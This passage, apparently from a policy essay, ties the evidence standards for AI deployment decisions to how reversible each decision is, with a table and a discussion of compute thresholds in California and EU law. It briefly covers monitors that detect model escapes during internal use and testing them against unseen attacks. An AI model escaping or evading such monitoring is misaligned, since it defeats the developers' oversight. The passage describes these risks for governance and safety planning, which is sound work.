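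Precaution also depends on a test that can tell models apart, and the virology test no longer does this for the leading models. Restricting all of them may still be right if the starting probability is high enough, but such a test adds no support for doing so.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

The same reasoning gives a minimum standard for each kind of decision, based on how easily the developer can reverse the decision, how serious a mistake would be and how strongly the evidence is linked to the harm.

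| Decision | How easily reversed | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Quickly, if staff notice the problem | Level 2 for the model and for the monitoring |
| Restricted release | Quickly | Level 2 on the capability reading |
| General release | Quickly if hosted, never if the weights are public | Realistic Level 2 tests and linked evidence on safeguards |
| Removal of safeguards | Quickly if hosted, but the harm may be permanent | Level 5 for common harms, strong linked evidence for catastrophes |
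| Statutory threshold | Slowly | Level 2 on the harm reading, then Levels 5 and 6 |

A developer can stop using a model internally within minutes, but the Hugging Face attack happened before any release and harmed outsiders. So before using a model internally, developers need to know what it can do, how reliably their monitors detect escapes, and how fast staff respond. OpenAI now relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's behaviour. This is sensible if it tests the monitors on attacks their designers have not seen.

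Capability tests are usually enough for a restricted release, because the developer can choose users it trusts, observe what they do and withdraw access. The release also produces data on real use, which the developer needs for the next decision. A mistaken restriction does more harm the longer it lasts, so the developer should set a date for reviewing it.

Nobody can require Level 5 evidence before a general release, because the public has not yet used the model. The developer instead needs linked evidence on what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold against determined users, and how much harm they prevent. Weakness in one part is more acceptable if the developer hosts the model and keeps counting incidents, but all the evidence has to be strong from the start if the developer plans to publish the weights.

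A year without a serious incident does not show that a safeguard was unnecessary, so a developer needs other evidence to justify removing it. For common harms, a randomised comparison of stricter and looser filters could provide that evidence. Such an experiment would be reckless for weapons, so the developer would need either a sensitive test that finds no dangerous capability in the unprotected model or good evidence that another safeguard blocks the same route to harm.

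A statutory threshold applies to every developer, and legislators may take years to correct a mistake. Current laws use the amount of computation used in training, which is a crude measure. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. These thresholds work like the age range for hepatitis C screening. They select which models to examine but don't establish that any of them is dangerous. A crude threshold is adequate when crossing it triggers a duty to test and report, which costs little compared with training such a model.

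A law that banned models above a certain test score would need much more evidence. Legislators would have to know that models above the score cause more harm in use, that the ban would reduce this harm and that its benefit would exceed its cost. If they must act before this evidence exists, they could copy NICE's approach to fracture software by adopting the ban for two years, requiring developers to supply the missing data and letting the ban lapse unless the data support it.
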